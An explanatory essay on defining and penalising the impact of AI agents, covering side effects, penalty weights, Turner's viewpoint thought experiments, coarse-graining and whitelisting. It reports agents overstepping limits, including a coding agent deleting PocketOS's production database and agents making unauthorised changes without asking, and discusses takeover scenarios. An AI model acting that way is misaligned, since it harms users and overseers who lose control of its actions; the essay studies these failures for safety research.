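# Defining impact for AI agents, and why the definition must hold from more than one viewpoint

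## Side effects and the reasons for measuring impact

An impact measure is a formula that gives a number for how much difference an AI agent's action makes. An agent is any AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a cleaning robot or a program that edits a company's code. AI safety researchers want this number mainly to subtract it from the agent's reward, so that the agent does its job and leaves most other things alone. Impact has proved hard to define because people disagree about what the action is supposed to make a difference to. A burst pipe matters a lot to the family downstairs and not at all to a family across town, and a formula that gives the pipe a single number has to account for both.

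### What a stated goal leaves out

Discussions of side effects usually start with a thought experiment from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and the reward depends only on the box. A penalty for broken vases would not stop the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and nobody can list every such side effect in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest.

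A side effect is a change that the agent causes but its task did not require. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has designed several impact measures, defines side effects in nearly the same way in an interview with the podcast AXRP.

The same gap gets much worse as agents become more powerful. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI with the goal "filter spam in this account". A weak system would sort messages, but a very powerful one could also satisfy the goal by shutting down the entire internet. Likewise, an AI could "cure" a person's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Designers can add exceptions, such as a ban on killing people, but the list has to grow with the agent's power.

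Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state this worry mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent whose objective scores only outcomes and that knows its environment well enough to find the highest-scoring plan. Under their conditions, virtually any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people value. An agent that does nothing or acts at random is safe. In their example of a coding agent for an electricity grid, an idle agent leaves the grid running as well as before, and an agent that acts at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

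The theorem concerns a perfect optimiser, which no real system is, and the remedy Marklund and colleagues propose is constraining the agent's capabilities. The theorem doesn't settle whether an impact penalty would help. It assumes that the designer's objective contains no information about the environment beyond what the designer's preferences contain, whereas a penalty on departures from what would have happened anyway uses information about the environment directly. Still, the result suggests that inaction is a sensible reference point, as most impact measures assume.

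Agents in commercial use already cause more ordinary damage. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some of the firm's customers could not find records for people arriving to pick up cars. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it hit a problem with login credentials. It improvised a fix and, with a single command, wiped a storage volume that nobody had asked it to delete.

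The PocketOS deletion only partly fits the vase problem. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) restrict the term "side effect" to effects that would remain even if the agent found the best possible behaviour for its reward, in order to separate faults in the reward from faults in the agent's learning. The PocketOS agent seems to have misjudged what its command would delete. If so, an impact penalty based on the agent's own predictions would have been low, and the deletion would still have gone ahead.

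Other cases resemble the vase example more closely. *What Breaks When LLMs Code* (2026), a study of failures by coding assistants, counts 18 incidents (3.3 per cent) in which an agent corrupted or replaced a working feature while pursuing an unrelated objective. Another 48 involved direct financial loss, mostly because the agent set up more computing resources than the job needed. The code in those cases passed its syntax checks. Ordinary tests of agents can miss such failures, so *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) grades every run twice. One grader checks whether the agent finished the task. The other looks for several kinds of failure, including "collateral", an irreversible effect outside the task's scope. A run can pass the first check and still fail the second.

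### Penalising impact in general

If nobody can list every harm, perhaps the designer can discourage large changes of any kind. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to think this might work. First, side effects are similar across very different tasks (knocking over furniture is bad for a painting robot and a cleaning robot alike), so one good solution might carry over to many agents. Second, people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an unplanned disruption is more likely to hurt than to help. The second reason holds only on average, and they concede that an agent doesn't need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

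Armstrong and Levinstein write the proposal as

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility the agent gets from its actual task, such as filtering spam. R is the penalty function, a number that rises with the agent's impact and has no ceiling. The weight μ (mu) sets how much impact matters relative to the task, and U is the total that the agent tries to maximise. In this proposal, u should also have a ceiling that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise, the agent could accept any penalty, however large, in exchange for a still larger gain on the task.

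Nearly all the difficulty lies in defining the penalty term R. Lindner and colleagues write λ for the weight and split the penalty into a baseline, which is the situation the action's result is compared with, and a measure of how far the result deviates from it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the agent needs a model of the world to predict both, and that this model will be imperfect.

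### A robot, a vase and a few definitions

The rest of the literature relies on a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. A small version of the vase problem is enough to introduce them. The robot is on a grid, with the vase on the next square, the goal just beyond it, and a free row of squares alongside.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state. It can step in some direction or do nothing, which researchers write as ∅ and often call a no-op. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, which makes the set-up a *Markov decision process*. The *reward function* is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, whether or not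 the vase is broken.

Going straight takes two steps and the detour takes four. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step multiplies the eventual reward by 0.9, so the straight path is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the detour 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The robot therefore takes the straight path and breaks the vase.

The *value function* V(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect from state s, assuming it acts as well as possible. At the start, this is 0.81. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The Q-value is 0.81 for stepping straight ahead and 0.66 for stepping aside. Doing nothing for one turn has a Q-value of 0.9³, about 0.73, because the robot can still head for the goal on the next turn. Several impact measures compare Q-values like these.

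The natural baseline in this room is a robot that stands still beside an intact vase. Armstrong and Levinstein go further and compare with a world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. Inaction is a worse baseline in other settings, such as when the agent is already steering a car along a motorway.

### Choosing the weight

Suppose we now add a penalty R of 1 for breaking the vase and 0.1 for taking the detour, perhaps because the wheels mark the carpet. A robot that never moves scores 0. The robot takes the detour for any μ between about 0.17 and 6.6, so almost any sensible guess at μ will work. With a smaller μ it breaks the vase, and with a larger one it never moves.

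Suppose instead that the measure is crude and assigns the detour an impact of 0.8. The useful range of μ shrinks to between 0.77 and 0.82. A cautious designer who starts at μ = 1 and lowers it by a quarter at a time will find that the robot doesn't move at 1 and breaks the vase at 0.75. If the measure assigns the detour an impact of 0.85, no value of μ makes the robot take it.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn of both outcomes. The obvious procedure is to start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI does something useful. But a designer might take a million steps while the AI still does nothing, then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one on the next step. There may also be no safe range. Once people learn that a powerful AI has done anything at all, the news alone could affect economic policy or future AI research, in which case every useful action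 would have a large impact.

Naiff and Goel add that a designer may not notice leaving the safe range, because the agent can foresee long-term consequences that the designer can't. Tuning by trial and error works only if the designer can see the errors and survive them, as is the case with a broken vase.

A designer can still lower μ slowly and stop in time if R is far higher for catastrophes than for ordinary competent work. The width of the safe range depends on how much higher R is for the disaster than for the sensible plan. In the toy example the ratio was ten to one, and the range was wide. The method therefore depends on R having that gap, which tuning μ cannot create.

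Lindner and colleagues suggest some ways to interpret the weight. It converts units, since R and u may not measure comparable things. It can also represent the designer's doubt about the stated reward, so that the penalty should be heavier when the reward is more likely to be wrong. Or it can act as an implicit limit on impact, because maximising reward minus a weighted penalty can give the same behaviour as maximising reward under a fixed cap on impact. Amodei and colleagues had suggested setting such a cap directly, as an impact "budget". A budget is easier to explain to a client than a weight, but someone still has to choose its size.

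Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to keep the penalty strict and exempt the one effect that the designer wants. In their best example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, since saving the planet is a very large impact. So they imagine two AIs, one that outputs the horizontal coordinate and one that outputs the vertical. Each evaluates its impact only for the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate counts as low impact. Both AIs are in fact running, so the laser hits. The method fails if the two can observe each other, and few everyday tasks seem to divide this neatly.

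### What a measure might be for

People who argue about impact measures often want them for different purposes. One purpose is to guard against a mistaken goal. Machine-learning engineers routinely add a regulariser, a term that discourages a model from drawing extreme conclusions from little evidence. An impact penalty could similarly restrain an agent that is still learning what people want. The agent might start with laundry and dishes, then take on more consequential tasks as evidence accumulates and the penalty decreases. Alex Turner's 2019 series of posts *Reframing Impact* makes the boldest claim of this kind, that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from ruining things, without assumptions about that objective.

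Developers could also apply a penalty only during training and testing, when they don't yet know what a model is inclined to do, and remove it before release. A third use is to keep the penalty permanently in systems that have one limited job, such as answering questions, and shouldn't reshape the world while doing it. Speaking to AXRP, Krakovna describes work on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment", meaning that the agent may not do quite what people want, but it at least avoids turning the Earth into paperclips. The obvious objection to permanent limits is that a system with a penalty has to compete commercially with systems that have none.

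The last use does not require a penalty. A precise definition of impact might help researchers think about related problems, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction or shutdown, even if nobody builds the definition into an AI.

These uses have different requirements. A limiter for a deployed system has to allow useful work, while a temporary safeguard in testing can be clumsy. A concept that only has to clarify thought need not be computable, but it should match what people mean when they call something a big deal.

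That last demand concerns what impact *is*. Current practice mostly deals with a separate question, how to make an agent limit it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, instructs them to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer approaches that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. It recommends backups and trial runs before any irreversible step. Its examples of side effects range from spending money and deleting files to generating text, which technically uses up the user's time. It gives no formula for side effects and no way to rank one against another, so the model has to judge. Written instructions also don't guarantee compliance. Techzine points out that the safety rules in the PocketOS agent's prompts and configuration did not work as enforceable controls.

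Turner takes the questions in the opposite order. The first part of the series is about why some events strike people as big deals, and Turner turns to what to implement only later.

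## Why one definition must fit several viewpoints

People find it hard to say why something strikes them as a big deal, even when they are sure it does. *Reframing Impact* therefore starts with invented events, and readers imagine each one from several viewpoints before Turner offers any theory.

### Pebbles, asteroids and traffic

The main character is XYZ, a robot from the planet Pebblia. XYZ is a Pebblehoarder, so it cares only about collections of pebbles. (Turner adapted the idea from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about creatures that sort pebbles.) One day every pebble on Pebblia turns into a block of obsidian, which Pebblehoarders consider worthless. For XYZ this is about as bad as the destruction of Earth would be for a human, at least if XYZ doesn't know that anyone can make more pebbles. A human on Earth wouldn't much care, and one living on Pebblia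 might worry, but mainly about relations with the Pebblehoarders.

Next, people on Earth learn that someone is torturing humans on Iniron, a distant planet. Most people would want to help, although the torture changes nothing in their own lives. XYZ doesn't care, because the torture doesn't affect any pebbles. Even if XYZ were on Iniron, it would only wonder how the situation affected its own plans.

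Then an asteroid strikes Earth. This is terrible for everyone there, including XYZ, which can't hoard pebbles if it is destroyed. Humans elsewhere in the universe would feel the loss too, but a Pebblehoarder at home wouldn't mind.

*Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) gives two more examples, a traffic jam and an exploding sun. The jam matters a lot to commuters who are late and to nobody else, even though both groups want much the same things from life. The sun exploding would ruin almost any agent on Earth but might not affect an alien near another star. Learning that the sun won't explode would have a huge impact on people who grew up expecting it to, but it has none on us because we already assume the sun will be there tomorrow.

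In the table below, the distant human lives on Pebblia. Turner gives most of the verdicts, and the others, such as XYZ's view of the traffic, follow from the same reasoning.

| Event | Human on Earth | Human far away | XYZ on Earth | XYZ at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebblia's pebbles turn to obsidian | None | Small, a worry about relations with the Pebblehoarders | Huge if XYZ values all pebble collections, none if it values only those it has with it | Huge |
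| Torture of humans on Iniron | Large | Large | None | None |
| Asteroid strikes Earth | Huge | Large | Huge | None |
| Traffic jam on Earth | Large if late, otherwise none | None | Large if late, otherwise none | None |
| Sun explodes | Huge | Large | Huge | None |
| News that the sun will not explode | Huge if they expected it to, otherwise none | Large if they expected it to, otherwise none | Huge if it expected an explosion, otherwise none | None |

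Turner draws three constraints from these cases. First, impact depends on what a party values and where it is. XYZ and a human side by side on Earth can disagree about Iniron, and XYZ's verdict on the asteroid changes completely if it goes home, with its goals unchanged. Second, some impact is specific to agents with certain goals, while some affects nearly every agent in the same place. Third, impact is relative to what the party expected, as the last row shows.

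### Value impact and objective impact

Turner calls the two parts *value impact* and *objective impact*. Value impact matters only to agents with particular goals, as the loss of the pebbles does. Objective impact matters to almost any agent in that place, whatever its goals, as the asteroid does to everyone on Earth. Many ordinary events have some of both. In Turner's example, a promotion has value impact because the person cares about the new position, and objective impact because money is useful for many things.

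"Objective" here means independent of a party's goals, but not of where the party is. Finding $100 matters to nearly any agent, but it doesn't affect someone on another continent. The money's value to the finder also depends on the surroundings. If shops on Pebblia accept only pebbles, a banknote buys nothing there.

No event matters to every possible agent, because an agent that considers all outcomes equally good loses nothing even when an asteroid hits. Turner sets such agents aside as contrived. Nobody is likely to build one, since it would have little reason to do anything.

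The boundary between the two kinds of impact is less clear. A non-transferable gift voucher for a single chain of shops helps with some goals but not others. Turner draws no exact line, and expects any natural event to affect either a very high or a very low proportion of agents. On this view, only something artificial, such as a device that switches off every agent whose goal begins with a 0 in its code, would affect about half. The voucher looks like a fairly natural exception. But a measure may not need a sharp boundary if it can reflect how many goals an event affects, and by how much.

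Turner then gives readers fifteen minutes to find a single sentence, in everyday language, that explains why each event is or isn't a big deal. It has to work from all the perspectives, "from XYZ to humans". This is harder than it sounds. "It kills people" covers the asteroid but not the pebbles. "It was a surprise" copes with the sun, but XYZ could be as surprised as anyone by the news from Iniron and still not care. (Turner's own answer is that impact is a change in how well someone can get what they want.)

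The evidence behind the exercise is thin. Every entry for XYZ is a human guess about what it would be like to have XYZ's goals. Turner tried the first part of the series on about twenty people, and accepts that some of the conclusions may hold only for people with similar minds. *Reframing Impact* also asks readers who start with another conception of impact to consider whether Turner's still makes sense as something to call "impact". Passing that test doesn't show that a definition is the only reasonable one.

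### Why a formula for one party is not enough

An engineer might not care about explaining intuitions. There are also practical reasons to want a definition that works from more than one viewpoint.

Suppose a Pebblehoarder engineer builds a cleaning robot and penalises it for losing pebbles. In a human house, the robot protects the gravel but runs over the cat, because the penalty covers only what Pebblehoarders value. A human engineer's list of things to protect would have the same defect wherever non-human values also mattered.

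Basing the penalty on one party's values also undermines its purpose of guarding against a mistaken goal. Turner argued in 2018 that if the penalty relies on a second description of those values, it may well omit whatever the goal omitted. Anyone who could write a reliable measure of good and bad change would hardly need a penalty, because the agent could maximise the good instead.

Yudkowsky's article *low impact* argues that deciding which things an AI must not disturb takes complicated information about human values. "Change less overall" might be a simpler idea for an AI to learn, but researchers disagree about whether it is simple enough to learn without any information about human values.

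The agent has a viewpoint too, and its designers may not know how it describes the world. One of the problems listed on Arbital, an online collection of articles about AI alignment, is how to link an agent's goals to its model of the world when its designers don't know what that model will look like.

In *low impact*, Yudkowsky shows how this could break an impact measure. If designers define impact as how far atoms move from where they would otherwise have been, and the AI later decides that the world contains only quarks, the measure returns 0 for everything. Or designers might count how many things an action affects at all. An AI with a crude model of the world would then find that most actions affect a few things, but one with a better model would find that every action affects everything, because even a twitching thumb sends gravitational ripples across the galaxy.

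In both cases every action gets the same penalty. This doesn't change which action is best, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. The agent would have seemed safe in training, when its model was crude, and the failure might appear only once the agent was too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

In a comment on Turner's later post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues that the difficulty arises because an agent's utility is a function of variables in its own model of the world, rather than of the world's state. Two agents can therefore observe the same event but share no variables for comparing their judgments of it.

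Humans have a version of this problem. Naiff and Goel point out that someone who loses their faith stops seeing private blasphemy as serious, although the act hasn't changed. Naiff and Goel want an agent's idea of low impact to keep matching human intuition as the agent learns more, and in 2023 they found very little research on how to do this.

People also have to be able to foresee what the agent will count as small. *Low impact* suggests using a measure to sort a plan's effects by size and show the operators the large ones. This works only if the agent's list includes everything the operators would call large. The discussion below the article imagines ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. If the system ranks a catastrophic act 1,000th, nobody will check it.

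A participant in that discussion would rather have the agent learn which changes people consider problematic, using size as one clue among others. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, an agent that recognises a big change can at least give it a 1 per cent chance of being important. The participant adds that machine learning has a much better record than rules people write by hand. The reply is that nobody would know exactly what the agent had learned, and its rule might fail in some odd case, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. If people understood the core of the concept, they would have a better chance of predicting where it fails.

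Over the last decade, AI researchers have favoured learning over handwritten rules, and OpenAI's instructions also leave judgements about side effects to the model. It is therefore important to check whether a model's judgement matches people's. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) did this for actions in phone apps. The researchers developed a classification of impacts in workshops with experts, and found a significant gap in language models' understanding of the actions' consequences. The gap may be much smaller in current models, but their judgement still needs to be compared with people's.

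Finally, the people affected differ among themselves. Naiff and Goel expect this to be a smaller problem for impact than for values. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, they argue, though not on whether it was a good one. If d_A and d_B are the impacts that two people assign to an action, a cautious designer can use whichever is larger:

d = max(d_A, d_B)

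If the burst pipe counts as 8 for the family downstairs and 0 for the family across town, the cautious rule gives 8 and an average gives 4. If the designer also included a million people who never heard about the pipe, the average would be close to 0, even though the ceiling downstairs had still collapsed.

The cautious rule also has drawbacks. The most sensitive person sets the penalty for everybody, so adding people to the group can raise it but never lower it. With one Pebblehoarder in the group, resurfacing a gravel drive would count as a catastrophe. The rule also assumes that everyone's numbers are on the same scale, and someone who gives every action a 10 would control the result. Naiff and Goel offer no data for their claim that people agree more about impact than about value. The claim is plausible for two humans who both follow European politics, but XYZ, on Pebblia, would not think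 the invasion of Poland worth mentioning.

### What it would mean to agree

A definition that is agreeable to everyone cannot give every party the same number for the same event. In the pebble example, a high number is wrong for the human on Earth, a low number is wrong for XYZ, and a number in the middle is wrong for both.

A more modest aim is a shared formula that takes the viewpoint as an input. The formula I(e, p) gives the impact of event e on party p, where p covers the party's goals, abilities, knowledge and place. The function I is the same for everyone, but its results vary with p. A formula for walking time to the nearest station works the same way. Two people on different streets get different answers, and both are correct.

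The table is consistent with a formula of this kind, because each difference between entries in a row corresponds to a difference between the parties. On Earth, the human and XYZ have different goals, and they disagree only about the pebbles and Iniron. When XYZ goes home, it has the same goals in a different place. Its verdict on Iniron stays the same, but the asteroid, the traffic and the sun no longer matter to it.

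A shared formula is a weak requirement by itself, though, because a formula that only looked up each party's answer in the table would meet it and explain nothing. Turner's insistence on one everyday sentence helps, since such a sentence is too short to list the parties and their opinions.

Parties who receive different numbers can realistically share a ranking only for some actions, probably those whose impact is mainly objective. When choosing among those actions, an agent looking for the least disruptive plan would pick the same one whichever party's ranking it used. For example, XYZ and a human who are both on Earth rank the asteroid above a traffic jam. But a human ranks the torture on Iniron above the loss of the pebbles, and XYZ at home does the reverse.

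Even then, a ranking isn't enough to set a penalty. The crude measure in the vase example ranked the detour below breaking the vase but left almost no usable range for the weight μ.

### The properties Turner wanted in 2018

A year before the thought experiments, Turner had approached the problem with a list of sixteen properties that a good impact measure should have. Three of them bear directly on viewpoints:

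- *Value-agnostic*: an agent can compute the measure without a lot of complicated information about human goals.
- *Representation-agnostic*: if an agent describes the same events in different terms, it calculates roughly the same impact.
- *Environment-agnostic*: the measure works in any world that a computer could simulate, and not just in the one for which its designers tuned it.

To support the last property, Turner imagined a definition of impact that we, aliens, and intelligent beings inside the Game of Life would all agree on. The Game of Life is a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules.

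Humans and aliens can agree on a definition of impact and still disagree about nearly every event, provided that the definition is a shared formula. But the value-agnostic property limits which formula designers can use. To calculate I(e, p) for a human, they need the human's goals, and the property excludes that kind of information. If designers leave goals out, the measure gives XYZ and a human the same number whenever the two have the same place, knowledge and abilities. That result is right for the asteroid but wrong for the pebbles. Such a measure can capture objective impact, which may be enough to prevent catastrophes, but it can't explain every case in the table.

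Neutrality is also easy to achieve with a useless measure, as a commenter on the list showed. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 for its task and earns 0 for doing nothing, and the penalty is 2 for every course of action except doing nothing. Humans, Pebblehoarders and aliens would all calculate the same penalty in any world, but the agent would always do nothing, because anything else would score −1 at best. The commenter granted that this penalty lacks one of the sixteen properties, because it doesn't rest on a crisp, universal concept that makes sense. Turner acknowledged that judging whether a measure has this property is subjective.

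In July 2020 Turner added a note to the list saying he no longer supported this way of grading impact measures and referring readers to *Reframing Impact* instead. A designer could satisfy most of the properties on the list without ever defining impact, whereas the exercise with XYZ starts with that definition.

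## Impact as a change in the state of the world

XYZ and a human can agree that all of Pebblia's pebbles turned into obsidian, even though they disagree about whether it matters. This suggests measuring how much the world changes, regardless of what anyone thinks of the change. All parties share one world, so such a measure should favour none of them. Designers wouldn't have to describe human values to the agent, or decide whether the family downstairs counts for more than the family across town.

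Measuring impact as a change in the world's state has practical advantages too. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* points out that calculating how far a state has changed seems easier than working out whether people will mind, which takes a detailed understanding of human values. A state-based measure is also harder to evade by delegating, because it gives the same result whoever does the work. Naiff and Goel note that some measures cover only what the agent itself can do, so an agent might evade them by building a helper.

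### The problem of particles

The simplest way to measure a change in the state of the world would be to add up how far every particle moves. But every action disturbs particles everywhere, as the twitching thumb does, and Armstrong and Levinstein add that the differences grow with time. The total also doesn't measure how much a change matters, which is a lot if the AI eliminates all humans and hardly at all if the atoms that make up the US president end up slightly to the left of where they would have been.

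Some large effects shouldn't count as impact. Suppose an AI serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on election day. Partly as a result, the voter chooses Alice over Bob and decides a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call this breakfast high impact, because any trivial event could have swung the result. They propose counting only changes that someone could predict beforehand, which excludes the breakfast because Alice's chances at the time were about the same with apricots as with biscuits.

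In *low impact*, Yudkowsky worries that this confuses the world with our knowledge of it. For example, it might allow an AI to release poison as long as nobody knew whom it would hurt. The poisoning could still count as an impact, because the total number of deaths would rise predictably even if nobody could predict who would die. But the measure would have to include deaths, or something that changes with them.

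### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal is *coarse-graining*, describing the world in less detail so that trivially different worlds count as the same. Designers would choose millions or billions of varied variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds belong to the same cell, and so count as the same, if every variable has the same rounded value in both.

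Let V_w be the list of values in world w, and let X be the event that the AI is switched on. Impact is then

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|

For each cell, the formula takes the difference between the probability that the world ends up there if the AI is on and the probability if it is off. R is the largest of these differences.

Suppose the list has only two variables, air pressure in Dhaka (high or low) and share prices in Shanghai (up or down). That makes four combinations, and the probabilities below are invented.

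| | High, up | High, down | Low, up | Low, down | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 | – |
| Modest agent | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Takeover | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The modest agent leaves the future about as uncertain as before, while the AI that takes over steers the world into the same cell almost every time.

Nobody has to measure all these variables, because the AI estimates R itself. The variables don't need careful definitions either. "Shanghai closing numbers" could mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in a world where the exchange no longer exists and the wire carries noise. But designers must leave out any variable that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use.

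An AI that already controlled the world could set every variable on the list to its expected value. The list is therefore meant to catch the AI before it gains control, on the assumption that nobody can gain that much power without disturbing at least one of the variables. This assumption is plausible for a sudden takeover but less so for a gradual one through ordinary business and politics.

Another weakness of the formula, which the small table doesn't show, is that R depends on how finely designers divide the cells. If they divide the first cell into ten equally likely smaller ones, the takeover's R falls from 0.59 to 0.30, although nothing in the world has changed. With billions of variables, every cell may be very improbable. An AI could then move the world from one set of a million equally likely cells to a million entirely different ones, and R would be only one in a million.

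Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula might work. One repair is to compare the probabilities of groups of cells as well as single cells. This gives the same results in the table, doesn't change when the first cell is split in ten, and gives 1 in the million-cell case. But it is also much stricter, because the result can approach 1 if the AI reliably changes even one trivial listed variable.

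### Undetectable actions

Armstrong and Levinstein's second idea is that an action has low impact if nobody can later tell whether it happened. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had little effect on the world today.

To make this precise, they imagine an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power who examines the world at a later date, perhaps 50 years on. For each event at that date, the AI estimates how much the reasoner's probability would differ depending on whether the AI had been switched on. R is the expected size of that difference, and the goal is to keep it at zero.

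An ideal reasoner with all the evidence might always detect the AI, so they also suggest a second version in which the reasoner receives only a random sample of facts about the future. R is the smallest share of the facts that would make one answer (on or off) fit the evidence more than ten times as well as the other. A tiny sample would be enough to detect an AI that rebuilt the planet. R is higher for an AI that is harder to detect, so a designer would have to reverse the formula before using it as a penalty.

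Whether a change can be detected later doesn't match most people's idea of a big deal. The forgotten Londoner's life mattered to the Londoner. A week of agony that left no trace 50 years later would count as having no impact under this measure, whatever the victim thought.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing the overall shapes of the two probability distributions, since a powerful AI would probably make the future much less varied. However, an AI might steer the world towards its own goals and still produce a distribution with a similar shape. They also suggest checking the expected effect on many different utility functions, which already shifts the focus from the state of the world towards what people want from it.

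All these measures rely on the AI's own probability estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein admit they don't know what would happen if the AI modified the part of itself that makes those estimates.

### Lists of permitted changes

Turner's first proposal, in 2018, measured changes to familiar objects instead of billions of variables. In *whitelisting*, designers list the changes to objects that an agent may cause, and the agent pays a penalty for any other change. The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates which category each belongs to. If it is 90 per cent sure that an object is a vase, and knocking the object over reduces this to 5 per cent, the penalty is proportional to the 85 percentage points that moved to other categories. Each permission covers only one direction of change, so permission to turn shards into a vase does not also let the agent break one.

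Turner tested whitelisting in 100 random grid worlds, none larger than five squares by five. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The whitelisting agent broke none at reasonable amounts of noise in its object recognition, though it failed to complete its task in up to ten of the worlds as the noise increased. The worlds were already divided into objects, which made the problem easier.

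The method is only as good as its categories. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the drive is still a hard drive, so the agent receives no penalty. If an agent comes to see a floor as a collection of tiles, a rule against turning floors into tiles no longer stops it from pulling up the tiles. A list written by a human might also put pebbles and obsidian together under "stone", and then the agent could ruin Pebblia without penalty.

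By 2019 Turner had rejected the idea that impact is a change in the state of the world. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* lists events that feel like a big deal but change few or no objects, including losing your keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical test and losing your sight.

Lists of permitted changes work better in office software, where every change to a record is logged. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specified which changes were authorised for each task. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. The agents did worst on ambiguous requests. They were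 supposed to ask a question before changing anything, but in 38.8 per cent of those runs they made changes without asking.

These figures measure whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did. An unwanted comment on a ticket and a confidential email to the wrong client both count as violations, although the benchmark records which changes people outside the organisation can see.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its checks confirm only that the requested result exists, so an agent that also creates a second record still passes. It names AppWorld and AutomationBench as benchmarks that do check for unintended changes.

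### Distance in simulated worlds

Other researchers have measured the distance between states directly. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) turns the Game of Life into a test for side effects. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or clearing unwanted patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby earn it no points, and a careless agent destroys them.

To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare what happens with the agent to what happens if it never acts. They average each case over 1,000 time steps, because some levels are random, and then measure the difference with the *earth mover's distance*, which is roughly the least effort needed to rearrange one average arrangement of cells into the other. Moving a pattern one square produces a small distance, and destroying it produces a larger one. Two random scatterings of cells with similar densities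 are also close by this measure, so it handles chaos fairly well.

Wainwright and Eckersley described the measure as "somewhat ad hoc" and wanted it to match human intuition about the game. They used it only for testing, and trained their agents with a cruder penalty of a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels where nothing moved by itself, a moderate penalty gave the best trade-off, but the agents still caused a lot of damage. With a heavy penalty, they tended to do nothing.

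The crude penalty did worse in levels with spawners, which keep producing new life at random. Every new cell counted against the agent, so it preferred to destroy the spawners. This was partly because the penalty compared each state with the starting state. But counting changed cells also doesn't distinguish a fragile pattern from a random one that will soon grow back.

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, designed distance penalties that depend only on the final impact. Naiff and Goel give the charge for each step as

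γ d(next state) − d(current state)

where d is the distance from the baseline and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1 and an open door is at distance 1, a robot pays 1 when it opens the door and gets 1 back when it closes it. The intermediate distances cancel, leaving only the last one. In a range of grid worlds, these penalties prevented side effects while still allowing agents to finish their tasks.

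A program can read every square in a grid world, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that the real world is too complex to observe fully, so existing impact measures, which require observable states, are hard to apply to advanced agents. Measuring only the distance between two states also ignores whether anyone can return to the earlier one, as Krakovna noted in an article for the Future of Life Institute.

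### Planetary orbits and unreachable stars

The best-known objection comes from Armstrong himself, in *general alignment plus human values* (2021). Suppose an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison, so an AI that wanted to minimise displaced mass might kill everyone to correct the orbits.

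The Earth has more than ten trillion times the mass of all living humans. If impact is mass multiplied by distance, moving the Earth one millimetre counts as much as moving every living human more than 10 million kilometres.

Coarse-graining doesn't have this exact problem, because R compares probabilities and ignores mass. Killing everyone would certainly affect the Shanghai stock exchange. But if the list also included the planets' positions in a billion years, the orbital change alone could push R close to its maximum, and killing everyone would add almost nothing. Designers would have to leave those positions out, on the grounds that people don't care about them.

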